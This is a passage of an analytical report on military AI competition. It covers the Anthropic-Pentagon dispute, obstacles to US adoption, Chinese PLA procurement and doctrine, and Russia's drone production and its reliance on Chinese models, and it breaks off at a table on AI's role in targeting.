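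Amodei argued that frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Horowitz and Kahn's doubts about putting large language models on board weapons lend his first point some support. The clause would allow both uses wherever they are legal, and American law and policy do not ban autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limits were therefore stricter than the government's own, even if the Pentagon had no immediate plan to cross them.

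Much of the legal argument is about the penalty. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the supply-chain risk label also keeps contractors from building Claude into the Pentagon's systems. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a judge in a separate case found the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

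On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, upholding the exclusion by two votes to one under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a national security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also objected that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it.

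The administration is divided. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm its blacklisting of Anthropic in early September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But official policy has moved further toward Hegseth's position. Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

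The Pentagon still has frontier models despite Anthropic's refusal, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits Anthropic wanted. Both companies faced criticism and resignations. A company can withhold its model from a use it objects to, but it cannot prevent that use while competitors are willing to sell. The dispute has also hurt the Pentagon, which ordered the removal of Anthropic's model even though an official at one of its own agencies credited it with a fivefold increase in Maven's speed.

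### Eight obstacles to an "AI-first" force

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds and illustrates them with autonomous drones. The study relies on interviews, published records and Steckler's own service. It shows how each obstacle works but cannot measure how much delay each causes.

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that can run on a drone perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions |
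| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though some units left the Shadows at home |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts |
| Political obstacles | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones |
| Industrial challenges | Chinese drones make up over 80% of the world market |
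| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but was not ready for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | Ukrainian soldiers say a drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective; a new US Army course lasts three weeks |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

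Hegseth can remove some of these obstacles by order, but others will take years. The January memorandum describes data from two decades of operations as an American advantage that no other military can copy. Yet the manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy technology officer said the fleet captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Hegseth now requires officials who refuse a request for data to justify the refusal within seven days. That will help with offices that hoard data, but the military still has to collect the missing data and label what it has.

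Manufacturing may be even harder. One drone maker told reporters that building in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons. A Ukrainian producer working with a British partner finished more than ten points ahead of the runner-up in the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, which had more than $1 billion in contracts at stake.

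A programme can fail because of an organisation's culture even after the equipment arrives. The Army spent more than a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars on pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The drones took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Officers had few ways to report these problems and had good career reasons to stay quiet. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. A department that ranks AI projects by speed and adoption could repeat the mistake, because units would again have a reason to report success.

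Steckler expects a major war with a country such as China to remove most of the obstacles. But even with political will, the United States could not quickly build factories for parts that only China makes, or train thousands of units to fight in a new way.

Hegseth's memorandum lists testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, and the Pentagon had already cut its testing office heavily in 2025. Steckler would keep testing and human oversight but modernise both, partly because troops avoid tools they do not trust. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, an American warship captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using the system in combat. Better testing might have led him to install it sooner.

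The best evidence for moving faster comes from Ukraine, which has cut approval times for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a system fails, "we simply stop using it". This works because the drones are cheap, people still fly them and a failure is usually obvious. An AI agent that helps plan strikes for a whole command could make mistakes that are much harder to notice.

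## What is China building, and how does it expect wars to be fought?

China's armed forces, the PLA, expect to win a future war by breaking the networks that connect an enemy's sensors, commanders and weapons. In 2023 and 2024 they asked Chinese industry for AI to help with almost every part of that task, mostly through small projects with short deadlines. It is much harder to find out which projects produced working technology, or how far the Communist Party would let officers act at the speed AI makes possible.

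### From mechanized to intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three phases. Mechanization gives the armed forces modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them through networks, so that commanders can share data and direct precise strikes. Intelligentization adds AI to interpret the data, suggest decisions and control some of the weapons.

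*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the phases often overlap. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, called on the PLA to complete basic mechanization by 2020 and make progress on informatization, while also speeding up intelligentization. Ahmad (2025) notes that the defence white paper *China's Military Strategy* described war as moving towards informatization, and that its 2019 successor described a further move towards intelligentization.

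PLA writers also think of war as a contest between whole systems. To sink a warship 1,000 kilometres away, for example, a navy needs a satellite or aircraft to find it, a data link to report its position, a headquarters to order the attack and a launcher within range. If the data link fails, even an undamaged missile is useless. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), another CSET study, describes two Chinese concepts based on this idea. In system destruction warfare, the PLA tries to paralyse an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. In multi-domain precision warfare, it uses AI to find the weak points worth striking.

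This way of fighting favors the side that understands the other's network first, which is a strong reason to want AI. It also makes the PLA more vulnerable, because a force that depends on shared data loses more when an enemy jams or destroys its links.

### Lessons from American wars

PLA commentators often cite American operations as examples of effective unmanned combat, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a study by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. In April 2026 the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, called the US campaign against Iran a "turning point" and the first war in which AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The newspaper urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

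Chinese writers also follow individual Pentagon programmes. In October 2026, China Military Online published *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, an article on AI in command by two writers from the PLA's National Defence University. It discusses Maven, GenAI.mil and Agent Network, and concludes that the United States has moved from single algorithms to a combination of AI agents, data platforms and large models.

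The PLA had already invested in swarms and intelligentized warfare before the recent wars, so its attention to those wars doesn't necessarily show that they changed its plans. ISW argues that these earlier commitments influence what the PLA learns from the wars. An officer who wants money for AI can cite an American success to justify a project the PLA would have pursued anyway.

Xi gave the effort new political weight on 30 July 2026, two days before the PLA's 99th anniversary, when he told the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (translation quoted in Varma, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, 2026). He wanted the military to use more unmanned and intelligent technology, improve its networks and test rigorously under combat conditions. According to Xinhua's official account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调*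 (2026), Xi discussed technology only after insisting on the Party's absolute leadership of the armed forces and stricter supervision of major projects to prevent corruption.

The published account includes no budget or list of weapons. Xi had already called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" at the 2022 Party congress, according to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026). The July instruction therefore continued an existing policy.

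### What the PLA asked industry to build

Purchasing documents are more specific than speeches. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, published between January 2023 and December 2024, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. They found the requests using keywords and a language model, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests about robots, vehicles and chips for later studies.

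| Area | Examples of what the PLA wanted |
|---|---|
| Command | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles; forecasts of political events from news and other open sources |
| Sea | Recognition of submarines from sonar data; better homing for torpedoes |
| Land | Detection of camouflaged people; tracking of targets by combining satellite images and video |
| Space | Calculation of satellites' orbits and detection of unusual changes in them |
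| Communications | Tools to detect and interfere with satellite signals |
| Base security | More than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses, all in one request |

Many of the requests concern submarines, surface ships and satellites, areas in which the PLA sees the United States as strong. This is some evidence that the PLA is reacting to a rival by looking for ways to counter particular American advantages. Other requests, such as those for better weather forecasts at sea, are ones any large navy might make. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so their study is a better guide to the range of the PLA's interests than to its priorities.

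The PLA often gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. (Hegseth set a similar six-month deadline for the first demonstrations of his seven projects.) Most budgets were relatively small, and the researchers found no request for a major weapon system. They infer that the PLA is trying many ideas and expects some to fail. But many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest firms.

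The PLA's public requests show what it wants, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the proposals led to working systems or whether any unit adopted them. They also had no access to classified purchases, which may well include the PLA's largest and most advanced projects. Small public requests could therefore come from a military that is still experimenting or from one that keeps its serious programmes secret.

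### Cognitive domain operations

Chinese doctrine treats the human mind as another area of conflict, which the PLA calls the "cognitive domain". It consists of the emotions, perceptions, beliefs, values and reasoning that influence decisions. In cognitive domain operations, the PLA aims to weaken an enemy's morale, divide its society and influence its leaders. PLA theorists hope these operations could achieve political goals without open war, so they expect them to take place in peacetime as well.

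Taiwan is the clearest target. China combines air and naval exercises around the island with messages that resistance is hopeless. It has also published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese military officers whom it accused of spreading "separatist" propaganda.

Probasco and colleagues found requests for AI that could make this work faster and more precise. In one, the PLA wanted a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries made with AI. Operators could replace faces in videos and generate whole scenes with sound. Another was for a simulator to show how a message spreads through an online network and how opinion changes in response. The PLA also wanted tools to detect deepfakes, so part of the effort is defensive. A request for portable deepfake systems in Tibet suggests that some of the technology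 would be used on China's own population.

The documents do not show whether such tools change anyone's mind. A convincing forgery can still fail if people do not see it or do not trust its source.

### Who wins the contracts

A companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract. That total is tiny beside Chinese military spending, which is estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year.

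The researchers then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Number of repeat winners | Total value of contracts with known prices | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 (12%) | $242.9 million (63%) | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | $43.4 million (11%) | $161,438 |
| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 (72%) | $100.8 million (26%) | $170,048 |

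Newer companies have entered the market, but state firms still receive most of the money. Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Among the state firms, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) won the most contracts, with 90.

The figures call for some caution. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclose about their owners, and they expect many apparently private companies to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. More than a third of the contracts awarded to research institutions had no published price. An award also doesn't show that the supplier delivered a good product to the PLA.

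### Military-civil fusion in one company

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, shows how military-civil fusion can work. Its founder had been a deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, where he helped design the J-10 and FC-1 fighters. Regional governments in Fujian and Guangxi then invested heavily in the company. Tengden sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

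Tengden thus combined a state institute's expertise with regional government money, and the armed forces got a new supplier. Calling such firms "private" can be misleading.

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian and military economies since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it central to defence policy and put more emphasis on bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. Officials now use the term less often in public. It does not appear in the published account of Xi's July speech, though he asked for closer cooperation between the military and civilian authorities.

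The PLA has also turned to general-purpose commercial models. Probasco and colleagues found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, and requests for American-designed chips. University researchers have built military language models on top of DeepSeek's, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026). These military models are meant to combine intelligence from open sources, intercepted signals, satellite images and human informants, and produce finished assessments and warnings for commanders.

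Other Chinese systems are made for military or police use from the start. Defense One (2025) describes "Aiwu LLM+", an intelligence and planning system from a laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. It also describes a wargaming system called "War Skull", whose second generation dates from 2020. It is uncertain how well War Skull's simulations would apply to a real war. This evidence shows strong interest and active development, but not that any Chinese unit relies on a language model in its daily operations.

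### On display and in service

China's most impressive drone swarms are known mainly from demonstrations. On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed the Atlas swarm system carrying out a complete operation for the first time. The system consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), a report on the broadcast in the state-run Global Times, does not mention any unit equipped with Atlas. A planned demonstration also reveals little about how a swarm would perform against an enemy who jams its signals and shoots at it.

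In September 2026, CETC said that Chinese swarms made up of one type of drone are already mature and can reorganise themselves after losses. It still sees difficulties with mixed swarms under heavy jamming, with small targets against a cluttered background, and with coordination between aircraft, ground vehicles and ships. CETC also complained of duplicated projects and too much attention to hype, and asked for more realistic testing. These admissions are fairly credible because CETC has a commercial interest in making swarms look better than they are.

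There is better evidence that larger reconnaissance drones, such as the Rocket Force's TB-001, are in service. The PLA Air Force uses the GJ-3A, WZ-10 and WZ-7 to supply intelligence to the army, navy and Rocket Force, according to state footage described by Liang (2026) in *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut*. In the footage, the GJ-3A takes over surveillance when the other two aircraft return to base. The producers chose what to show, but they presented these drones as part of an existing force. Such surveillance is useful for finding ships at long range and doesn't require a swarm or an autonomous weapon.

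Equipment may not be ready for combat even after it reaches the troops. In May 2026 the PLA press gave a rare warning that training had to keep up with new weapons. It urged commanders to use the equipment boldly and practise for high-intensity war, The Star reported.

### AI and the authority of commanders

AI appeals to the PLA partly because few of its officers have combat experience. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. An inexperienced commander could ask the software for options that a veteran might think of without help. The Takshashila Institution warns that relying on the software this way could hide problems in training and in cooperation between the services.

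Recent purges have made experience even scarcer. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. The commission is the PLA's high command, and Zhang and Liu were its last two members with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi appointed in 2022 remains. He is a specialist in discipline who has never led troops in the field.

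Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, attributes both the purges and the interest in AI to Xi's distrust of his own commanders. The purges cannot explain why the PLA first turned to AI, since intelligentization was already official policy by 2019 and other armed forces want similar tools. But the purges probably make advice from software more attractive.

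The PLA's official position is still that human commanders have the final say over the use of AI. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. In 2018, 45 articles explicitly stated this principle, and by 2025 the number had risen to 153 a year. The newspaper's coverage of AI grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim counted articles by keywords, which measures how often the newspaper repeats the principle but not how sincerely officers believe it. PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, so it is good evidence of the military's official view.

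The PLA also has to settle which commanders can make decisions. Inside a PLA unit, a Party committee oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. A target may move while a commander waits for approval from above. Between 30 July and late November 2026, PLA Daily published at least four articles in favour of more freedom for frontline commanders, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). The first appeared on the day Xi spoke to the Politburo about the Party's absolute leadership.

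Several PLA writers have looked for an answer in Delta, the Ukrainian software that combines reports from drones, satellites and open sources into a shared picture of the battlefield. The two National Defence University writers cite reports that a team of ten Ukrainians using Delta defeated two NATO battalions in a 2025 exercise. On 2 November, two researchers at the PLA's Air Force Research Institute wrote that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower" and explained how Delta speeds up attacks. They said Ukrainian troops can strike without asking again if the target is inside their assigned area and their superiors have already delegated the authority.

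According to this account, Delta's speed depends as much on units already having permission to fire as on software. The PLA could copy Delta's shared map and gain little if every unit still had to ask before firing.

A PLA Daily commentary of 18 October proposed a compromise. A frontline unit's authority would expand automatically under a sudden threat and shrink again when the situation settled, while large operations would stay under central command. The commentary also favoured delegation because long-range weapons can easily destroy a large, fixed headquarters, and a unit that already has authority can keep fighting after its superiors have been killed or cut off. The danger is that junior officers would have the most freedom during sudden threats, when they have little time to check what is happening.

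The PLA appears to be delegating some decisions in training, on a small scale. *作战指挥席迎来"军士模块长"* (Li, 2026), a PLA Daily article, describes an air force regiment in northern China that put sergeants in charge of parts of an air-defence unit. Battalion and company commanders now set the main task, and the sergeants decide how to move in convoy, camouflage positions and pack up equipment. The article does not list opening fire among these decisions. One sergeant's superiors rejected his first plan because he had considered how to operate the equipment but not how to hide it or resupply it with ammunition.

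AI could also strengthen control from the top. A general in Beijing could see the same battlefield on a screen as a junior officer, and may be tempted to direct every move. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *辩证看待精确指挥，探讨其内涵特点与实践路径*, another PLA Daily article, warn commanders against such interference because it suppresses initiative. They add that more data can create new confusion rather than reduce it.

Officers who are afraid to report bad news may also feed poor information into the software. The Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia (FPRI, 2025) argues that planning tools trained on politically filtered reports could make Chinese leaders overconfident about a war over Taiwan. This risk is plausible but has not been observed in a particular Chinese system. The National Defence University paper warns that as algorithms produce more of the assessments of strike results, mistakes will do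 more damage the faster the algorithms work. It calls for human review and a clear record of who was responsible.

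## How does Russia compete with fewer resources?

Russia lacks the money, chips and researchers to match the United States or China in AI, so it concentrates on weapons it can build cheaply and change quickly. It supports them with cyber operations, propaganda and a large nuclear arsenal. China, Iran and North Korea supply some of what it cannot make.

### Information confrontation

The technical side of what Russians call information confrontation includes hacking, jamming and the defence of Russia's own systems. The psychological side tries to influence what soldiers, voters and leaders believe, in both peace and war. The two can support each other. If hackers cut the power in a town, a rumour that its mayor has fled becomes easier to believe. *The Future Russian Way of War, Part 4* (Vendil Pallin and Pynnöniemi, 2025) likewise describes Russian cyber warfare as part of broader thinking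 about information security.

Moscow also wants to control the information that reaches Russians. In Russian thinking, a state's sovereignty extends to its information space, so censoring a foreign website at home and hacking a network abroad are part of the same struggle.

According to Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (2025), Russian military writers expect a state at war to first gain information superiority by knowing more than its opponent, deciding faster and deceiving it. That helps the state win control of the air, and its ground forces then deal with whatever resistance remains. Before 2022, some of these writers thought information weapons could have effects similar to nuclear weapons. The invasion of Ukraine did not follow the expected sequence, because Russia never won control of the air. Russian thinking has turned back, at least for now, towards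 winning large conventional wars.

### Do Russia and China imagine the same future war?

Puranen and Kukkola examined whether China and Russia are developing a shared "paradigm of warfare", a common understanding of what war is like, which weapons win it and what makes a state strong. They gathered Russian military and foreign-policy journals, and Chinese books, academic articles and newspaper commentary, published from January 2014 to October 2024. They coded the references to AI, grouped them by theme and condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the beliefs on which the rest of a country's military thinking depends. They found seven in Russia and six in China.

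| Subject | Russian core assumptions | Chinese core assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI makes command faster and better informed, in a supporting role | AI transforms the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons; people and AI form a "hybrid intelligence" |
| Robots | Robots with growing autonomy will fight on land, at sea, in the air and in space | Much the same |
| Organisation | None | Large, costly platforms give way to shifting groups of people and small machines |
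| Information | Information superiority decides wars | Good information is no longer enough; a force must also think faster and disrupt the enemy's thinking |
| Conflict short of war | No separate assumption; part of the struggle for information superiority | War extends to economic, cyber and psychological pressure |
| Military power | AI changes its quality; AI also offers a cheap, asymmetric answer to stronger rivals | AI changes its nature and could let China leap ahead |
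| Deterrence | AI could upset nuclear deterrence | None |
| Sovereignty | A great power must control its own information technology | None |

Puranen and Kukkola conclude that China and Russia have similar ideas about AI in warfare but do not share a paradigm. Chinese writers expect AI to change the whole form of war and see this as an opportunity. Russian writers mostly fit AI into older ideas about deterrence and information warfare, and see it more as a threat. Puranen and Kukkola think the two may converge as Russia comes to rely more on Chinese technology, probably with Chinese ideas dominant. Russia's traditionalism and its view of itself as a great power are obstacles to this convergence.

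Russia and China both measure themselves against the United States and fear falling behind it, so a change in American thinking would probably change their plans too.

Journal articles are an imperfect guide to what the Russian or Chinese military will do. While Russian theorists wrote about futuristic conflicts, the Russian armed forces kept preparing for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. In China, the PLA and the Communist Party define the official terms of the debate, so Chinese writers may agree out of discipline as much as conviction.

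### "Sovereign" AI with Chinese parts

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. Its defence ministry adopted a separate concept for military AI in 2022. In November 2025 Putin ordered a new headquarters to lead the AI industry because an existing government centre lacked the administrative resources, according to KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that at a Kremlin meeting in April 2026 Putin linked AI to national defence and demanded that Russia train its own models without relying on foreign software libraries.

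On 26 November 2026 Putin called for another update of Russia's national AI strategy. He also wanted the law to define which operations an AI agent may carry out only under human control, according to Luan's (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency, *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*.

Russia's first federal AI law took effect on 1 September 2026. It distinguishes "sovereign" models, which a Russian developer must control throughout and be able to reproduce in full, from "national" models, which may include foreign components under open licences. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* notes that both kinds must also pass a government check for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

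The second category is there because four of Russia's five main models are built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to newspaper tests described in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Yandex, Russia's largest search company, admits in its documentation that it uses Qwen. The exception, GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, failed some fairly basic tasks in the same tests. In late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of the voting site Arena, according to To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

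Sanctions are a large part of why Russia has fewer resources. Its recorded imports of advanced AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level, though that figure leaves out some shipments through third countries. Smuggling has also become harder. Grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, bne IntelliNews reports. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while one campus near Memphis, owned by the American company xAI, already runs at 1.3 gigawatts. Russian chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, while American firms are already moving to 2 nanometres.

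Russia has also lost many of the people it would need to compete. Officials say at least 100,000 information-technology specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. One emigrant who worked in the industry gave a personal estimate that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers have left.

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Kiselev (2026) traces Russia's lag in AI to weak property rights, courts that are not independent and a lack of political competition. Entrepreneurs have little reason to build valuable companies if powerful people can take them. Kiselev goes too far in predicting that concentrated power always ends in technological stagnation, since a small circle also holds power in China, whose AI models are close behind the American ones. The war and the sanctions explain Russia's recent decline more directly.

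### Cheap weapons in large numbers

Russia has been much quicker to organise for drone warfare than to develop AI models. In November 2025 it officially established the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones in the air, at sea and on land. The comparable American command is still being set up. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) names Colonel General Denis Lyamin as the Russian branch's commander and lists eight brigades, though the list is an outside analyst's reconstruction and may be wrong in its details. The branch is meant to centralise command and supply, develop tactics and bring drone units into other formations, such as artillery brigades.

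Production figures are harder to trust because most come from the two sides in the war. In July 2026 a deputy defence minister said deliveries of drones to the army had more than doubled from 2025, according to Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026). The same month Russia's industry minister said the country was making drones "by the millions", the state broadcaster RT reported. If the total is in the millions, most of the drones must be small, short-range aircraft.

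Ukraine estimates that Russia can make more than 36,000 Geran long-range attack drones a year, according to the Ukrainian news site vlasti.net. The Geran is the Russian version of Iran's Shahed. Its body needs carbon fibre, and the only Russian supplier is the Alabuga-Volokno plant in Tatarstan. *Russia's secret plan to supercharge kamikaze drone production* (Lanktree and Kine, 2026) cites documents from the state nuclear company Rosatom on a plan to expand the plant. The expansion would add 500 tonnes of carbon fibre a year by 2029, which the weapons analyst David Albright estimates is enough for about 28,000 more drones, a 78% increase over present capacity.

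Ukrainian officials and a committee of the US House of Representatives judged the documents authentic. Satellite pictures of workers clearing land next to the plant are good evidence that the project has started, but not that it will finish on time. Engines, electronics or explosives could also run short before carbon fibre does.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in September that Russia planned to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions alone. He was citing internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, according to *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026). If the figure is right, it is five to eight times the $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion that all Russian companies together have budgeted for AI hardware.

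Labour is scarce in this industry as well. At least 40 civilian schools and universities involve students in making attack drones or parts for munitions, according to Militarnyi's *At Least 40 Russian Educational Institutions Involve Students in Drone and Munitions* (2026).

### How a weaker power sets the pace

A state without the best technology can still make others react if its weapons cost more to stop than to build. Ukraine is expanding its production of interceptor drones because Russia's new jet-powered Shaheds get past its defences more often than the older ones. The United States copied the Iranian Shahed design for its LUCAS drone.

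Russian forces have also turned artillery repair units into workshops that modify drones near the front, as Vikram Mittal described in Forbes in September 2026. These workshops can respond to a new kind of jamming without waiting for a factory to redesign the aircraft. But each unit may end up with slightly different drones, which complicates supply and training. That may be one reason Moscow wants a central drone branch.

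Cyber operations offer another cheap way to impose costs, since a small team can force thousands of organisations to pay for defences.

Russia's nuclear forces give it influence even if it lags in AI. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Putin unveiled it in 2018 as one of several weapons that could evade American missile defences, and in October 2025 he announced a successful test under nuclear power. Radio signals travel badly through seawater, so Poseidon would probably have to steer itself for most of a long voyage. If officers set its destination before launch, however, it would not be an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because it would not choose its own target. Russia has published little about how the torpedo's guidance works or whether anyone could recall it.

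Poseidon also fits the Russian concern with deterrence that Puranen and Kukkola describe. Russian writers fear that AI will help an enemy find and destroy Russia's nuclear forces in a first strike, so Moscow has a reason to want weapons that could survive one.

### What passes between Russia, China, Iran and North Korea

The evidence is stronger for what Russia receives than for what it gives in return, because goods are easier to trace than knowledge. Customs offices record shipments and investigators can examine wreckage, but a briefing for foreign officers may leave no public trace. One claim about what Russia gives is a warning in the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* that it may transfer drones with AI targeting to China and Iran in exchange for resources and weapons.

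| Flow | What passes | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China to Russia | AI chips | Strong: in trade data, China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of Russia's imports in 2024, up from 22% in 2021 |
| China to Russia | AI models | Strong: Yandex documents its use of Qwen |
| China to Russia | Chemicals for carbon fibre | Moderate: press reports describe disguised shipments; China says it controls such exports strictly |
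| Iran to Russia | The Shahed drone and its design | Strong: wreckage and large-scale Russian production |
| North Korea to Russia | Troops, shells and missiles | Strong: both governments have confirmed the troops, and investigators have identified missile debris |
| Russia to China | Battlefield lessons | Weak on direct transfers: China's interest is clear, but its officers can also learn from public sources |
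| Russia to Iran and China | Drones with AI targeting | Weak: the Jamestown Foundation describes a possibility, not a delivery |
| Russia to North Korea | Help with making attack drones | Weak to moderate: the claim comes mainly from Ukrainian intelligence |

The Ukrainian site h.ua reports that the chemical shipments to the Alabuga plant came from Jilin Chemical Fiber Group and were labelled as civilian materials. The Rosatom documents list replacing imports as one of the expansion's aims, so Moscow seems to regard its dependence on China as a weakness. China's share of Russia's chip imports is also limited evidence of friendship, because Chinese chipmakers serve domestic customers first, and bne IntelliNews reports that Russian buyers can wait years.

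### Does the lag in AI matter on the battlefield?

Russia is a secondary player in AI by nearly every civilian measure. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* says that Russia still fields weapons with AI, often using smuggled chips, and describes the result as crude, lethal and "ethically unconstrained".

Russia can partly make up for its limited supply of chips because a drone's program for recognising trucks needs far less computing power than a frontier model. Years of combat have also given Russia video of real targets filmed under jamming, and its forces can test new versions of the software against a live opponent within days. However, Ukraine collects the same kind of data, and software trained on vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do badly against ships in the Pacific.

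Russia's willingness to take risks speeds up its learning, but it also leads to failed attacks and endangers civilians and Russian troops. Not all Russian officers dismiss these dangers. Puranen and Kukkola found that some military scholars had warned about the ethical risks of AI in combat since the early 2020s and expected autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop. In December 2025, the two researchers still judged AI to be mostly "an emerging and imaginary element" in the war in Ukraine. If they are right, much of Russia's strength there comes from mass production and practice.

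Combat experience helps least with work that needs large models, such as sifting intelligence for a whole front or searching software for flaws. Russia can use Chinese open-weight models for that work. Alibaba could stop releasing new ones, but the copies already in Russia would keep working.

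## What have AI and drones changed in combat so far?

In the wars in Ukraine and Iran, AI has mainly sped up the work that leads to a strike, while people still approve most targets and fly most drones. Cheap drones have changed the fighting more than AI has. By the usual estimates, drones now cause most Russian casualties in Ukraine, though nearly all those estimates come from Ukraine or its supporters.

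### What AI does in an attack

An attack has five steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding whether and how to strike, striking, and assessing the result. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, is the fullest public account of AI in American targeting. It relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which makes Maven, so it is more informative about what the software can do than about how often it fails.

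| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
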